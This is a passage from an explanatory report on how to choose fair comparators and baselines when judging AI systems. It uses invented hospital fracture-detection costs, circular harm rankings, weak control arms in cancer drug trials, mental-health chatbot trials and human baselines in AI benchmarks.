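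Those 10 misses are an example of *deadweight*, an improvement that would have happened anyway. So is the time that doctors without a scribe saved in the UCLA trial. An AI company shouldn't get credit for either.

The UK government warns that a proposal will look too attractive if officials overestimate the costs and risks of business as usual, and too unattractive if they underestimate them. It also advises officials to show the full costs and benefits of each option rather than setting business as usual to zero and listing the differences. Suppose a hospital spends £200,000 a year on reading X-rays, and an AI tool could read them on its own for £150,000. A table of differences would show only minus £50,000 for the tool, which is harder to interpret without the two totals.

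In the United States, the corresponding guidance for regulations is Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The version in force dates from 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. The default baseline probably changed little, because Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, found that both the 2003 text and the 2023 draft encourage a "no-action" baseline. This baseline is the agency's best estimate of what the world would look like without the regulation, so it is a forecast too. Under the 2003 text, agencies should consider using more than one baseline when several are reasonable and the choice makes a large difference.

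Circular A-4 covers the rules that agencies write for other people. For their own use of AI, agencies follow the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose use could have significant effects. According to *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, an agency must examine the system's potential risks and benefits. It must also complete an impact assessment, before and during deployment, that covers the system's purpose, expected benefit, performance and continuing effects. Agencies had 365 days to document that they follow the minimum practices, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

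To estimate an expected benefit, an agency has to choose a baseline, even if it never writes it down. The memo also requires agencies to reuse existing government models, code and assessments of AI performance, so a system that another agency already runs belongs on the list of alternatives. Agencies must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs badly, which only works if they have kept something to go back to. The memo also directs agencies to favour American AI products, which could remove the best option for reasons unrelated to performance.

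### What justifies striking an option off

Under the *Green Book*, officials compare about five options in detail. They drop any option that doesn't meet the proposal's objectives or another essential requirement, such as affordability. But they always keep business as usual, even if it is unacceptable, as the baseline for comparing the other options.

Which options stay on the list then depends largely on the wording of the objective. If the hospital's objective is to introduce an AI tool by next April, the radiographer is ruled out immediately. The UK government recommends describing outcomes instead of outputs where possible, which in this case would mean fewer missed fractures. But a numerical target can also decide the comparison in advance, and the person who sets it may not notice. An objective of halving the 100 misses rules out the AI tool, which leaves 60, and keeps the radiographer,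 who leaves 50. An objective of cutting them by a third keeps both.

Faria is stricter about exclusions. Earlier evidence that an option is poor value is a sound reason to drop it, but any other criterion could remove the best option. The risk is small if an option has almost the same costs and benefits as another on the list, so two AI tools with similar prices and accuracy can share a row. If there is no usable evidence on an option, a calculation may be impossible, but the option is still worth listing with a note that nobody has measured it, since a reader who never sees it will assume it doesn't exist.

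The hepatitis C evaluation shows how much benefit can be lost by listing too few alternatives. For patients with one type of the virus, the best single course of treatment had a net benefit of 10.20 QALYs per patient, after subtracting the health that the same money could have bought elsewhere. When the analysts also allowed one treatment to follow another, the best option had a net benefit of 10.31. Leaving out the sequences would have lost 0.11 QALYs per patient, or about 40 days in full health.

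Averaging several current practices together can also hide a better option. Suppose a radiographer already checks half of a hospital's X-rays, so the hospital misses 75 fractures a year instead of 100. Using the AI tool for every patient, in place of both arrangements, would improve on this by cutting missed fractures to 60, but using it only where there is no radiographer would cut them to 55. Faria calls the average of several current practices a "blended comparator" and considers it appropriate only if the new technology would displace each practice in proportion to its present use. Otherwise, each practice needs its own row in the comparison.

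### Working up the list by cost

The hypothetical hospital has narrowed its list to four options. Their yearly costs are also hypothetical and, for simplicity, are given as amounts above current spending.

| Option | Extra cost per year | Fractures missed | Cost per miss avoided, compared with doctor alone | Cost per miss avoided, compared with next best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor alone | £0 | 100 | | |
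| Rule-based alert | £30,000 | 90 | £3,000 | drops out |
| AI tool | £40,000 | 60 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Radiographer's second look | £60,000 | 50 | £1,200 | £2,000 |

Incremental analysis, which NICE committees use for drugs, starts with the cheapest option and works upwards. The alert costs £30,000 and avoids 10 misses, or £3,000 per miss. The AI tool costs another £10,000 and avoids another 30 misses, or £333 per miss. Anyone willing to pay £3,000 per miss for the alert would also pay £333 per miss to upgrade to the AI tool. This rules out the alert, even though it is cheaper than the AI tool and better than the doctor alone. If the AI company charged by the image, the hospital could spend the alert's £30,000 on using the AI tool for three quarters of its X-rays and avoid 30 misses instead of 10.

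With the alert removed, the next best alternative to the AI tool is the doctor alone. The AI tool costs £40,000 more than the doctor alone and avoids 40 misses, which is £1,000 per miss avoided. Moving from the AI tool to the second look costs a further £20,000 and avoids 10 more misses, which is £2,000 per miss avoided.

The right choice now depends on how much the payer is willing to spend to avoid one missed fracture. Call this amount λ. The net benefit of an option, in pounds, is

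λ × (misses avoided) − (extra cost).

| | Doctor alone | Alert | AI tool | Second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = £1,500 | £0 | −£15,000 | **£20,000** | £15,000 |
| λ = £2,500 | £0 | −£5,000 | £60,000 | **£65,000** |

A payer willing to spend £1,500 should pick the AI tool, and one willing to spend £2,500 should pick the second look. If the payer is willing to spend less than £1,000, the hospital should leave things as they are.

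If the £1,500 payer had compared the second look only with the doctor alone, the cost would have been £1,200 per miss avoided, which is within the limit. The payer would have hired the radiographer and ended up £5,000 worse off than with the AI tool. The £1,200 is an average over 50 avoided misses. The AI tool could have avoided 40 of them for £1,000 each, so the last 10 cost £2,000 each, which is above the payer's limit. The AI company's favourite comparison misleads the £2,500 payer in the same way. It shows that the AI tool costs £1,000 per miss avoided, well below that payer's limit, but it leaves out that the second look is worth £5,000 more.

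Small errors can also change the choice. The UK government tells officials to correct for optimism bias, the tendency to be too hopeful about a proposal, by raising their estimates of its costs and lowering those of its benefits. If the AI tool missed 64 fractures instead of 60, switching from the tool to the radiographer's second look would cost £1,429 per miss avoided. A payer willing to spend £1,500 per miss avoided should then hire the radiographer. Because a difference of only four fractures in 10,000 X-rays can change the decision, a hospital in this position might sensibly run a trial before signing a contract.

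Adding a fifth option to the table can also change the answer. Suppose that for £40,000 the hospital could have a radiographer on only the shifts with the most misses, and that this would avoid 45 of the 50 misses that a full second look avoids. This option costs the same as the AI tool and misses five fewer fractures, so the hospital can rule out the AI tool. Extending the radiographer's hours to every shift would then cost £4,000 per further miss avoided, and both payers should choose the part-time radiographer.

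### When pairwise comparisons go in a circle

Incremental analysis compares each option with the next, so it works only if the comparisons don't go in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Comparisons of costs or of the number of misses never do this, but comparisons of how many people each option harms can, as the tuberculosis example that Sawant and Stensrud published in December 2025 shows.

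Their target is a definition called counterfactual harm. A treatment *b* harms a patient, relative to the standard of care *a*, if the patient's outcome would be worse with *b* than with *a*. In a population, the probability of harm is

P(Y<sub>b</sub> < Y<sub>a</sub>),

where "<" means "is a worse outcome than". A simple rule based on this definition is to switch from *a* to *b* if *b* would help at least as many patients as it would harm.

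The example concerns people with latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet made them ill. There are six possible outcomes, from worst to best: (1) death within a year, (2) extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, (3) multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, (4) latent tuberculosis, (5) a cure with side effects and (6) a cure without side effects. Sawant and Stensrud invented these results:

| Treatment | Results |
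|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

A trial shows these proportions but not how each patient would have fared under the other option, so it gives only a range for the share of patients helped. Half of the patients recover on strong antibiotics, and all of them are better off than they would be untreated. The other half get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, which is worse than latent tuberculosis but better than death, so the treatment helps only those who would otherwise have died. Depending on how many of them there are, the share of all patients helped is between 1/2 and 2/3.

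By similar reasoning, compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. Following the rule therefore means switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong to weak. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients.

A group of six patients shows the circle. Their proportions are based on a population that Sawant and Stensrud describe, and the numbers are the outcomes listed above.

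| Patient | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B and C | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| D and E | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for patients A, B, C and F. Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for A, D, E and F. No treatment is better than weak antibiotics for B, C, D and E. Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment therefore helps four patients and harms two at each step, even though everyone ends up where they started.

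The circle arises because the rule counts people and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Strong antibiotics save F's life, and weak ones spare A some nausea, yet each counts as one patient helped. The expected-utility ranking that Sawant and Stensrud prefer rests on a definition called interventionist harm. Treatment *b* is harmful relative to *a* if the average utility, *u*, of its outcomes is lower:

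E[u(Y<sub>b</sub>)] < E[u(Y<sub>a</sub>)].

An ordinary trial is enough to estimate these averages, because nobody needs to know what would have happened to the same patient on another treatment. If the six outcomes have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics average 6, weak ones 5 and no treatment about 4.2.

Defenders of the counterfactual definition can answer that this ranking depends on the utilities. Utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 keep the outcomes in the same order but reverse the ranking, with averages of 5 for strong antibiotics, 5.8 for weak ones and 6.7 for no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that suitable utilities can produce any ranking of the three options. Their method guarantees consistency, but somebody still has to decide how bad drug-resistant tuberculosis is compared with death, and patients may disagree.

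The defenders can also point out that the problem needs more than two possible outcomes. If a fracture is either missed or found, and each new miss cancels one avoided miss, counting people gives the same answer as comparing averages. The tuberculosis example is also artificial, since Sawant and Stensrud designed it to show the circle as cleanly as possible. This second point is weaker, because the circle appears for many ways of pairing up the outcomes, including the realistic case in which patients who do well on one treatment tend to do well on another.

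A more promising defence is to keep the baseline fixed. The definition measures harm against the standard of care, and the circle appears only because the standard changes after every switch. If we compare every treatment with no treatment, strong antibiotics come first and there is no circle. However, the result then depends on the baseline. Among the six patients, weak antibiotics come first if the baseline is strong antibiotics, and no treatment comes first if the baseline is weak antibiotics. The defence works where there is a good independent reason to use one baseline, such as patients already getting that treatment, but it doesn't help someone choosing among three new options.

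Some versions of the rule give harms more weight than benefits, in the spirit of "do no harm". If a harm to one of the six patients counts more than twice as much as a benefit, none of the three switches is acceptable. That ends the circle, but it leaves patients on whichever treatment they happened to start with, even if that is no treatment and one of the six will die.

At the invented hospital, a missed hip fracture can be far more serious than a missed broken toe. Once severity matters, there are more than two outcomes, and counting the patients who are better or worse off with each option could rank the options in a circle. The hospital can avoid this by estimating the QALYs lost through each type of miss and using total QALYs in the cost table. This could change the ranking. If the radiographer's second look catches more hip fractures and the AI tool catches more broken toes, the £1,500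 payer may have been wrong to choose the AI tool.

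## Recognising a baseline that is too weak or too demanding

Most published claims about an AI system compare it with only one alternative, so the reader has to judge whether that comparison is fair. A *straw-man comparator* is weaker than what people would otherwise use, so it makes the system look better than it is. The opposite mistake is to compare the system with something its users couldn't have had, which can hide a real benefit.

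The best evidence on straw-man comparators comes from trials of cancer drugs. Guidelines set out which treatment each group of patients should get, so an outsider can check whether a trial's control group got the recommended one.

### How often cancer trials use a weak comparator

The control arm of a trial is the group of patients who don't get the new drug. *Analysis of Control Arm Quality in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019), by Talal Hilal and two colleagues, reviewed 143 US cancer drug approvals from January 2013 to July 2018. The team set aside 48 that were based on trials with no control arm, which left 95. For each of these, they looked up the treatment that guidelines and published research supported a year before the trial started enrolling patients.

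A control arm was classed as suboptimal if the trial stopped doctors from choosing a recommended drug, specified a drug other than the recommended one, or used a control drug that an earlier randomised trial had already shown to be worse than an available alternative. Sixteen of the 95 approvals (17%) relied on a trial with a suboptimal control arm.

Hilal, Gonzalez-Velez and Prasad (2020), in *Limitations in Clinical Trials Leading to Anticancer Drug Approvals*, found a higher share in a wider set of approvals, which included new uses of drugs already on the market. Of 122 trials designed to show that a drug was better than its comparator, 31 (25%) had a suboptimal control arm.

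In *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined 453 late-stage trials in China that companies needed for drug approval and that ethics boards had passed between 2016 and 2021. They compared each control treatment with Chinese guidelines already in print at the time. They judged a control suboptimal if the guideline didn't recommend the treatment, recommended it in a different combination, or ranked another treatment higher. Sixty trials (13.2%), which planned to enrol 18,610 patients in mainland China, had suboptimal controls. The researchers gave another 24 trials the benefit of the doubt, for example where the control treatment appeared in a later guideline.

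The highest figure comes from breast cancer trials. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds 'Standard Care' Treatments in Breast Cancer Clinical Trials Not Always Standard*, Rachel Dear's team at the University of Sydney checked 210 trials from 2004 to 2014 against the guidelines of the time. In 60 of them (29%), the control arm got the wrong drug or the wrong dose. The share was 13% for trials that recruited in the United States and 39% for those that recruited only elsewhere.

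These percentages don't show that Chinese trials are fairer than American ones. Dear's team counted wrong doses, which Zhang's team did not, and Hilal's teams looked only at trials that had led to an approval. The 39% is also based on American guidelines, so it may include trials that gave patients the best treatment available in their own country. But in the wider American study, only 3 of the 31 weak control arms used a drug because it was easier to get outside the United States.

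A weak comparator should make a positive result more likely, and the evidence suggests that it does, though not conclusively. In the Chinese study, all 12 trials with weak control arms and published results were positive, compared with 78 of the other 93 (84%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang and colleagues also cite a larger set of trials from major cancer journals, in which 33 of 43 trials with weak control arms were positive (77%), compared with 177 of 344 others (51%). Chance is a less likely explanation for that difference, but the two groups of trials may also differ in other ways, such as who paid for them.

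### Four ways to weaken a comparator

**An inferior treatment** was the most common problem in the 2019 study, found in 11 of the 16 cases. Zhang's team describe a trial for HER2-positive breast cancer in which the control patients got chemotherapy and a placebo, although the guideline recommended drugs that target HER2. A placebo alone can also be too weak. At least 61% of the placebo patients in a prostate cancer trial called AFFIRM went on to another treatment when their cancer got worse, according to the review *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*. Their doctors clearly had other treatments to offer, so the trial probably overstated the drug's benefit.

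A comparator that is fair in one country can be too weak in another. In February 2022, an American advisory committee rejected sintilimab, a lung cancer drug, partly because its trial used chemotherapy as the comparator although American patients could already get immunotherapy.

A baseline is too weak if a company tests its fracture-detection tool against a junior doctor working alone when guidelines recommend a second look by a radiographer. A company makes the same mistake when it compares its largest language model with a rival's smallest one.

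A baseline can be too weak because it restricts the available options. In 4 of the 16 cases, doctors could choose the control treatment, but only from a list that left out a recommended drug. A trial like this can look generous because the doctors had a choice. Tests of AI against doctors who can't use their usual tools have the same flaw, as would a test of two coding assistants in which only one could run the code it had written.

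**A treatment already known to fail.** In the remaining case, control patients received a treatment they had already had, even though repeating it was known not to help. *Twelve mutations, three trials, and five different labels* criticises trials of another type of prostate cancer drug on similar grounds, because they gave some control patients a second hormone-blocking drug from the same class as one they had already taken. Similarly, a hospital might compare an AI system with an old warning system whose pop-ups nurses have learned to dismiss. If the AI system caught more emergencies, that would only show it was better than something the hospital had in effect stopped using.

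**A comparator given at the wrong dose** is the hardest type of faulty baseline to spot, because the comparator's name is right. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) collected trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. Two doctors read 30 abstracts of company-funded trials, with the drug names and doses hidden, and judged which drug each favoured. They judged that 27 (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug.

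The title describes a circle like the one in the tuberculosis example, but this one arose from different companies running different trials. Heres and colleagues found several ways in which a trial could have favoured the sponsor, and doses were among the clearest. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses caused more side effects with no extra benefit. Some trials still allowed 12 mg. Trials often capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. The researchers noted that they had no proof that these choices changed the results.

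A later analysis makes the suspicion about doses more plausible. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. The results no longer formed a circle. Olanzapine did better than risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone did better than quetiapine. Clozapine did better than risperidone when patients took more than 400 mg of clozapine a day. Heres and colleagues had criticised trials with a lower average dose than that.

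Testers can underdose or overdose an AI system too. A language model's score depends on how long it may reason, how many attempts it gets and how good its instructions are. Developers who spend weeks adjusting these for their own model and then run a rival's on default settings are underdosing the rival. A tester who sets a rival fracture detector to flag every faint shadow is overdosing it, because it will miss very little but raise so many false alarms that no doctor would want it.

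### Fast models and slow solvers

Weak comparators are also common in machine-learning research, where no regulator checks the choice. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews attempts to speed up simulations of flowing liquids and gases with machine learning. Engineers normally run these simulations with numerical solvers, which compute the flow step by step, but a trained model may be faster. Of 76 papers that reported beating a standard solver, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

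McGreivy and Hakim propose two rules for comparing a model fairly with a solver. The two should be compared at equal accuracy or equal runtime, and the solver should be efficient for the problem.

A weak baseline can exaggerate a model's speed advantage, as an invented example shows. A model simulates the air around a wing in 1 second with an error of 5%, while a standard solver takes 100 seconds with an error of 0.1%. The model looks 100 times as fast. But the solver can also run on a coarser grid, which lowers its accuracy to the model's level and its time to 2 seconds. At equal accuracy, the model is only twice as fast. If a different solver, better suited to air at this speed, needs half a second for the same accuracy, the model takes twice as long as the best alternative.

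Running the solver at needless accuracy was like giving the comparison drug at the wrong dose in the drug trials, and picking the slower solver was like comparing against an inferior treatment. An engineer who needs an error of 0.1% can't use the model, however fast it is.

The 79% figure is dated and covers one narrow field, so it can't establish how often today's AI papers use weak baselines. The review also found signs that researchers tend not to publish disappointing results, so even a fair published comparison may show a better result than is typical.

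### What researchers compare mental-health chatbots with

Chatbots for depression and anxiety are a good test case because researchers have compared them with many different baselines. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a review from August 2026, found ten studies of language models that give or support therapy. The comparators included experienced therapists, trainees and family doctors, and some studies had no comparator.

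Results can look very good when a study has no comparator. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for Slingshot AI, followed 305 adults who used the company's chatbot between May and September 2025. Symptoms fell a lot, with effect sizes of 0.93 and 0.79. An effect size, written *d*, is a difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. Researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. But people tend to sign up for help when they feel worst, so regression to the mean could explain part of the fall.

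Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the best-known trial, which tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at the college. The trial gave 106 people with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders four weeks of unlimited access, and put a control group of 104 on a waiting list. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety.

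Both percentages describe the users alone, but people on the waiting list also improved. In the trial's results in *NEJM AI*, depression scores fell over the eight weeks by 7.93 points among users and by 4.22 points among people on the waiting list. The difference of 3.71 points is still a substantial effect, but it means Therabot accounted for a little under half of the headline improvement in the trial.

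Even 3.71 may be too high, because being on a waiting list isn't quite the same as getting nothing. Someone promised treatment next month may put off calling a doctor or trying something else. The people with the chatbot also knew they had it, expected it to help, and spent about six hours using it. A trial can separate these effects from the therapy by using an *active control*, which gives the comparison group something else to do for about as long. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary of the Therabot trial from their own research centre, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau call for an active control and a comparison with in-person therapy.

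A Czech and Dutch team has since tested a different chatbot against an active control. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) analysed 147 adults in three groups. One group used ChatMind, an app built for a short, solution-focused form of therapy. Another talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third got no chatbot for the first three weeks. The main depression questionnaire is scored from 0 to 27.

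| Comparison | Extra fall in depression score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMind against no chatbot | 2.67 points | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT against no chatbot | 2.47 points | 0.44 |
| ChatMind against ChatGPT | 0.19 points | 0.03 |

The therapy app had a moderate effect compared with nothing and almost none compared with a free general chatbot. ChatMind's makers could truthfully advertise 2.67 points, but the bottom row is the relevant one for a customer who already has ChatGPT.

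The trial was too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good. The plausible difference ranges from ChatMind being 2.6 points better to 2.2 points worse. More than a third of the participants didn't fill in the final questionnaire. Only 17 of the 44 people in the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 38 of the 60 in the ChatGPT group, so ChatMind may have failed to beat ChatGPT partly because it was less pleasant to use. Neither chatbot's advantage over using no chatbot reached the roughly 3.3 points that researchers usually require to call a change noticeable to the patient.

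Other recent trials have picked harder comparators. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided 45 students among a chatbot for practising emotional skills, a general chatbot and a static web page. The students kept up their practice in 71% of weeks with the specialised chatbot, 53% with the web page and 42% with the general chatbot. This suggests that a chatbot won't always beat a page of text, although the result may not hold up, with only about 15 students in each group. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) gave its control group an AI tool that an American mental health charity had already offered to the public on a large scale, so beating it is stronger evidence for a new system than beating a waiting list.

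Pooling the trials doesn't remove the problem, because an average over different baselines doesn't show how chatbots compare with any one of them. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* combined 17 comparisons in young people and found an effect size of 0.43 for depression against "various control conditions". For chatbots that generate their own text rather than picking from prepared replies, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, from November 2026, found an effect size of 0.40 for depression and almost no effect on anxiety. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that rule-based chatbots did best when compared with control groups that received nothing, and that solid evidence on language models was still missing.

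### When a therapist is the wrong comparator

Jacobson, the Therabot trial's senior author, said the results were comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial had no group treated by therapists, so his claim is an indirect comparison without a common comparator, which the German agencies would reject.

If a proper trial found that therapists did better than a chatbot, the result would matter a great deal to an insurer planning to replace therapy sessions with the chatbot. It would be little help in judging whether the chatbot benefits the many people who have no therapist. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment, and 8% in poorer countries. Waiting times average more than three months. In the United States, according to Dartmouth, there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety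 for every available provider.

A baseline can therefore look weak and still be right. Germany's assessments of drugs for rare diseases are an example. *Results of health technology assessments of orphan drugs in Germany* looked at 78 questions that the agencies had to answer about such drugs. For 33 of them, supportive care or watchful waiting was the only comparator available. Drugs in this position were almost twice as likely to prove an added benefit as drugs with an active comparator. Nobody had set up a straw man. The patients had no other treatment, so a drug that worked at all was a real gain for them. (The type of disease may explain part of the difference, since most of the cancer drugs had active comparators and most of the others didn't.)

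The fair baseline for a chatbot is usually a mixture, because its users would have done different things without it. In an invented example, depression scores improve by 4 points with the chatbot.

| What the user would have done without the chatbot | Share of users | Improvement without it | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen a therapist | 20% | 7 points | 3 points worse |
| Used a general chatbot | 30% | 3 points | 1 point better |
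| Nothing | 50% | 2 points | 2 points better |

The average improvement without the chatbot is

0.2 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.3 points,

so the chatbot adds 0.7 points per user. A trial with a waiting list would have reported a gain of 2 points, and a trial against therapists a loss of 3. Both trials could be flawless, and both would be badly wrong about what happens when the chatbot goes on sale.

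The average also doesn't show that a fifth of users end up worse off. If the company could refer those people to a therapist, it would remove their losses and keep everyone else's gains, raising the average gain from 0.7 to 1.3 points per user. That would help more than a small improvement to the chatbot itself.

### "Better than nothing"

Supporters of chatbot therapy often argue that it only has to be better than nothing, since most people get no treatment. This baseline is often close to the truth. Almost 75% of the Therabot group were getting no drugs or other therapy. Refusing them a useful chatbot doesn't get them a therapist, just as turning down the X-ray tool doesn't get the hospital a radiographer.

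But people who have no treatment today may still get it later. The Therabot trial recruited people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, and someone who answers an advertisement for a mental-health trial is already looking for help, so some of them might have found a therapist within a few months. In the invented example, if everyone else would have done nothing, the chatbot does good on average only if fewer than 40% of its users would otherwise have seen a therapist. To find out whether a product's users fall below that threshold, its maker could ask new users whether they are on a waiting list or have an appointment, and check a few months later what happened to people who signed up but never used it. People who never used it would differ from users in other ways, so this gives only a rough answer.

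A baseline of "nothing" also usually includes some help, such as talking to friends, seeing a family doctor or looking for advice online. *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* notes that many people already describe using ChatGPT for emotional support, although it wasn't designed for therapy. If several products are better than nothing, that baseline gives no reason to choose one over another. A health service should then compare them with each other, as in the incremental analysis of the fracture options, and the Czech trial suggests that the price of a paid therapy app could be hard to justify.

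The chatbot may not be better than nothing outside the trial. Staff monitored Therabot's conversations, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 of its replies. The trial showed that a chatbot backed by a clinical team beat a waiting list, but not that the chatbot would do so if a company sold it without the team. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health. For a person in a crisis, a bad reply can be much worse than no reply, and a trial with about a hundred users is too small to show how often such replies would occur.

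The hardest objection to test is that a cheap substitute can take away the pressure on a health service to provide something better. Suppose a region plans to open a therapy service in two years and could offer a chatbot now. Compared with offering nothing, the chatbot improves each patient's score by 2 points, and a therapist improves it by 5. The number of new patients is the same each year, and the table adds up the average gains over five years.

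| Plan | Total over five years |
|---|---|
| No chatbot, therapy from year 3 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Chatbot now, therapy from year 3 | 2 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 19 |
| Chatbot now, therapy a year late | 3 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 16 |
| Chatbot now, therapy two years late | 4 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 13 |

The chatbot is worth having if it delays the therapy service by a year, but not if it delays it by two. A three- or eight-week trial can't detect such a delay, because it doesn't affect how many therapists anyone hires. The critics have no figures for its length either, so the risk of delay is more a reason to set and publish a date for the better service than to refuse the chatbot. In a region with no plan or money for a therapy service, there is nothing to delay, and "better than nothing" is a strong argument.

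### Signs of each error in a published claim

A good first step is to ask what the users would do if the product disappeared tomorrow, and to look for that option in the study. Several things suggest that the comparator is too weak:

- The claim gives an improvement but no comparison group, like "51% fewer symptoms". The figure for the control arm is usually somewhere in the paper, and subtracting it takes a minute.
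- A guideline from before the study recommends something other than the comparator.
- Many people in the comparison group switched to another option as soon as they could, as the placebo patients in AFFIRM did.
- The paper describes in detail how the developers set up their own system, but gives one line to the rival's version, settings and instructions.
- The new system is faster or cheaper, but the paper doesn't compare the two at the same accuracy.
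- Each company's studies find that its own product wins.

Claims that an AI system has failed deserve the same suspicion. The baseline may be too demanding if it is an expert most users could never see, or could see only after months of waiting. Another sign is a study that counts only the AI system's mistakes, which in effect compares it with perfection. The alternative's price and opening hours also matter. A therapist who costs £80 an hour and works on weekdays is a real alternative for some of a chatbot's users, but not for someone with no money who is awake at three in the morning.

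## Setting the human standard: which people, with which tools

Claims that AI does better than therapists, doctors or drivers rest on a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task as the AI system. Whoever sets the baseline has to choose those people and decide how much time they get, how much they are paid, and whether they may look things up, ask a colleague or use AI themselves. Each choice can change their score. A specialist with a textbook and a colleague to consult will diagnose more patients correctly than a family doctor working alone from memory, so an AI system could do better than the family doctor but worse than the specialist.

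Developers often cite tests of general-purpose AI models to claim "super-human" performance. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, and used it to review 115 baselines from such tests. They concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure the difference between people and AI reliably. Even if a test was sound, a reader who can't find out whether people had a calculator doesn't know what their score means.

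### Who the people are and what they may use

Four tests show how much these choices vary. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) contains questions meant to be easy for people. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests the cognitive abilities of language models. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build AI agents for business tasks, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studies how people and AI can do better together.

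| Test | People | Time and pay | Help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's First Exam* | 4 per question | No time limit, usually 1 to 2.5 minutes per question | Pen and paper or a plain notepad |
| *AwarenessBench* | 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students, 12 IT engineers | Up to about 5 hours, $70 | Calculator and dictionary, but no search engine or AI |
| *AppSci-Bench* | 2 per task | About 4 hours per task | An AI coding assistant |
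| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* | 424 online workers | About 3 minutes per question, £15 an hour | Internet and AI, but not AI alone |

The right choice of people and tools depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Humanity's First Exam* barred people from using tools because the models had none. The same ban would make little sense in a study of whether to replace office workers, who have a calculator and often a chatbot at work.

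*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes, as a general standard, comparing an AI system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school and who get the same instructions and tools. This suits a test of general abilities but not a specialist task such as reading mammograms, which most adults can't do. Giving both sides the same tools can also be less equal than it sounds, because a model that has learned from medical textbooks brings much of their content into the exam, while a doctor without a book has only memory.

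The human baseline also depends on how researchers combine people's answers. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. Many participants seemed to make little effort, so the researchers defined "human" performance as the 80th percentile of the 20 scores on each problem. That is a reasonable way to deal with careless answers, but it can set a baseline higher than any participant's own score. Suppose 5 of the 20 people solve each problem, and it is a different five each time. The baseline would be 100%, even though the average person solves 25% of the problems.

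Keeping only the questions that most people solved can also raise the human score. For *Humanity's First Exam*, people tried 315 questions and got 80.3% of their answers right. The researchers then removed every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved, along with some others. On the 136 questions left, the same people scored 90.8%. This filter is fine for showing that the questions are easy for people, but some questions will have passed because of lucky answers, so a new group would probably score a little lower.

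### Doctors without textbooks

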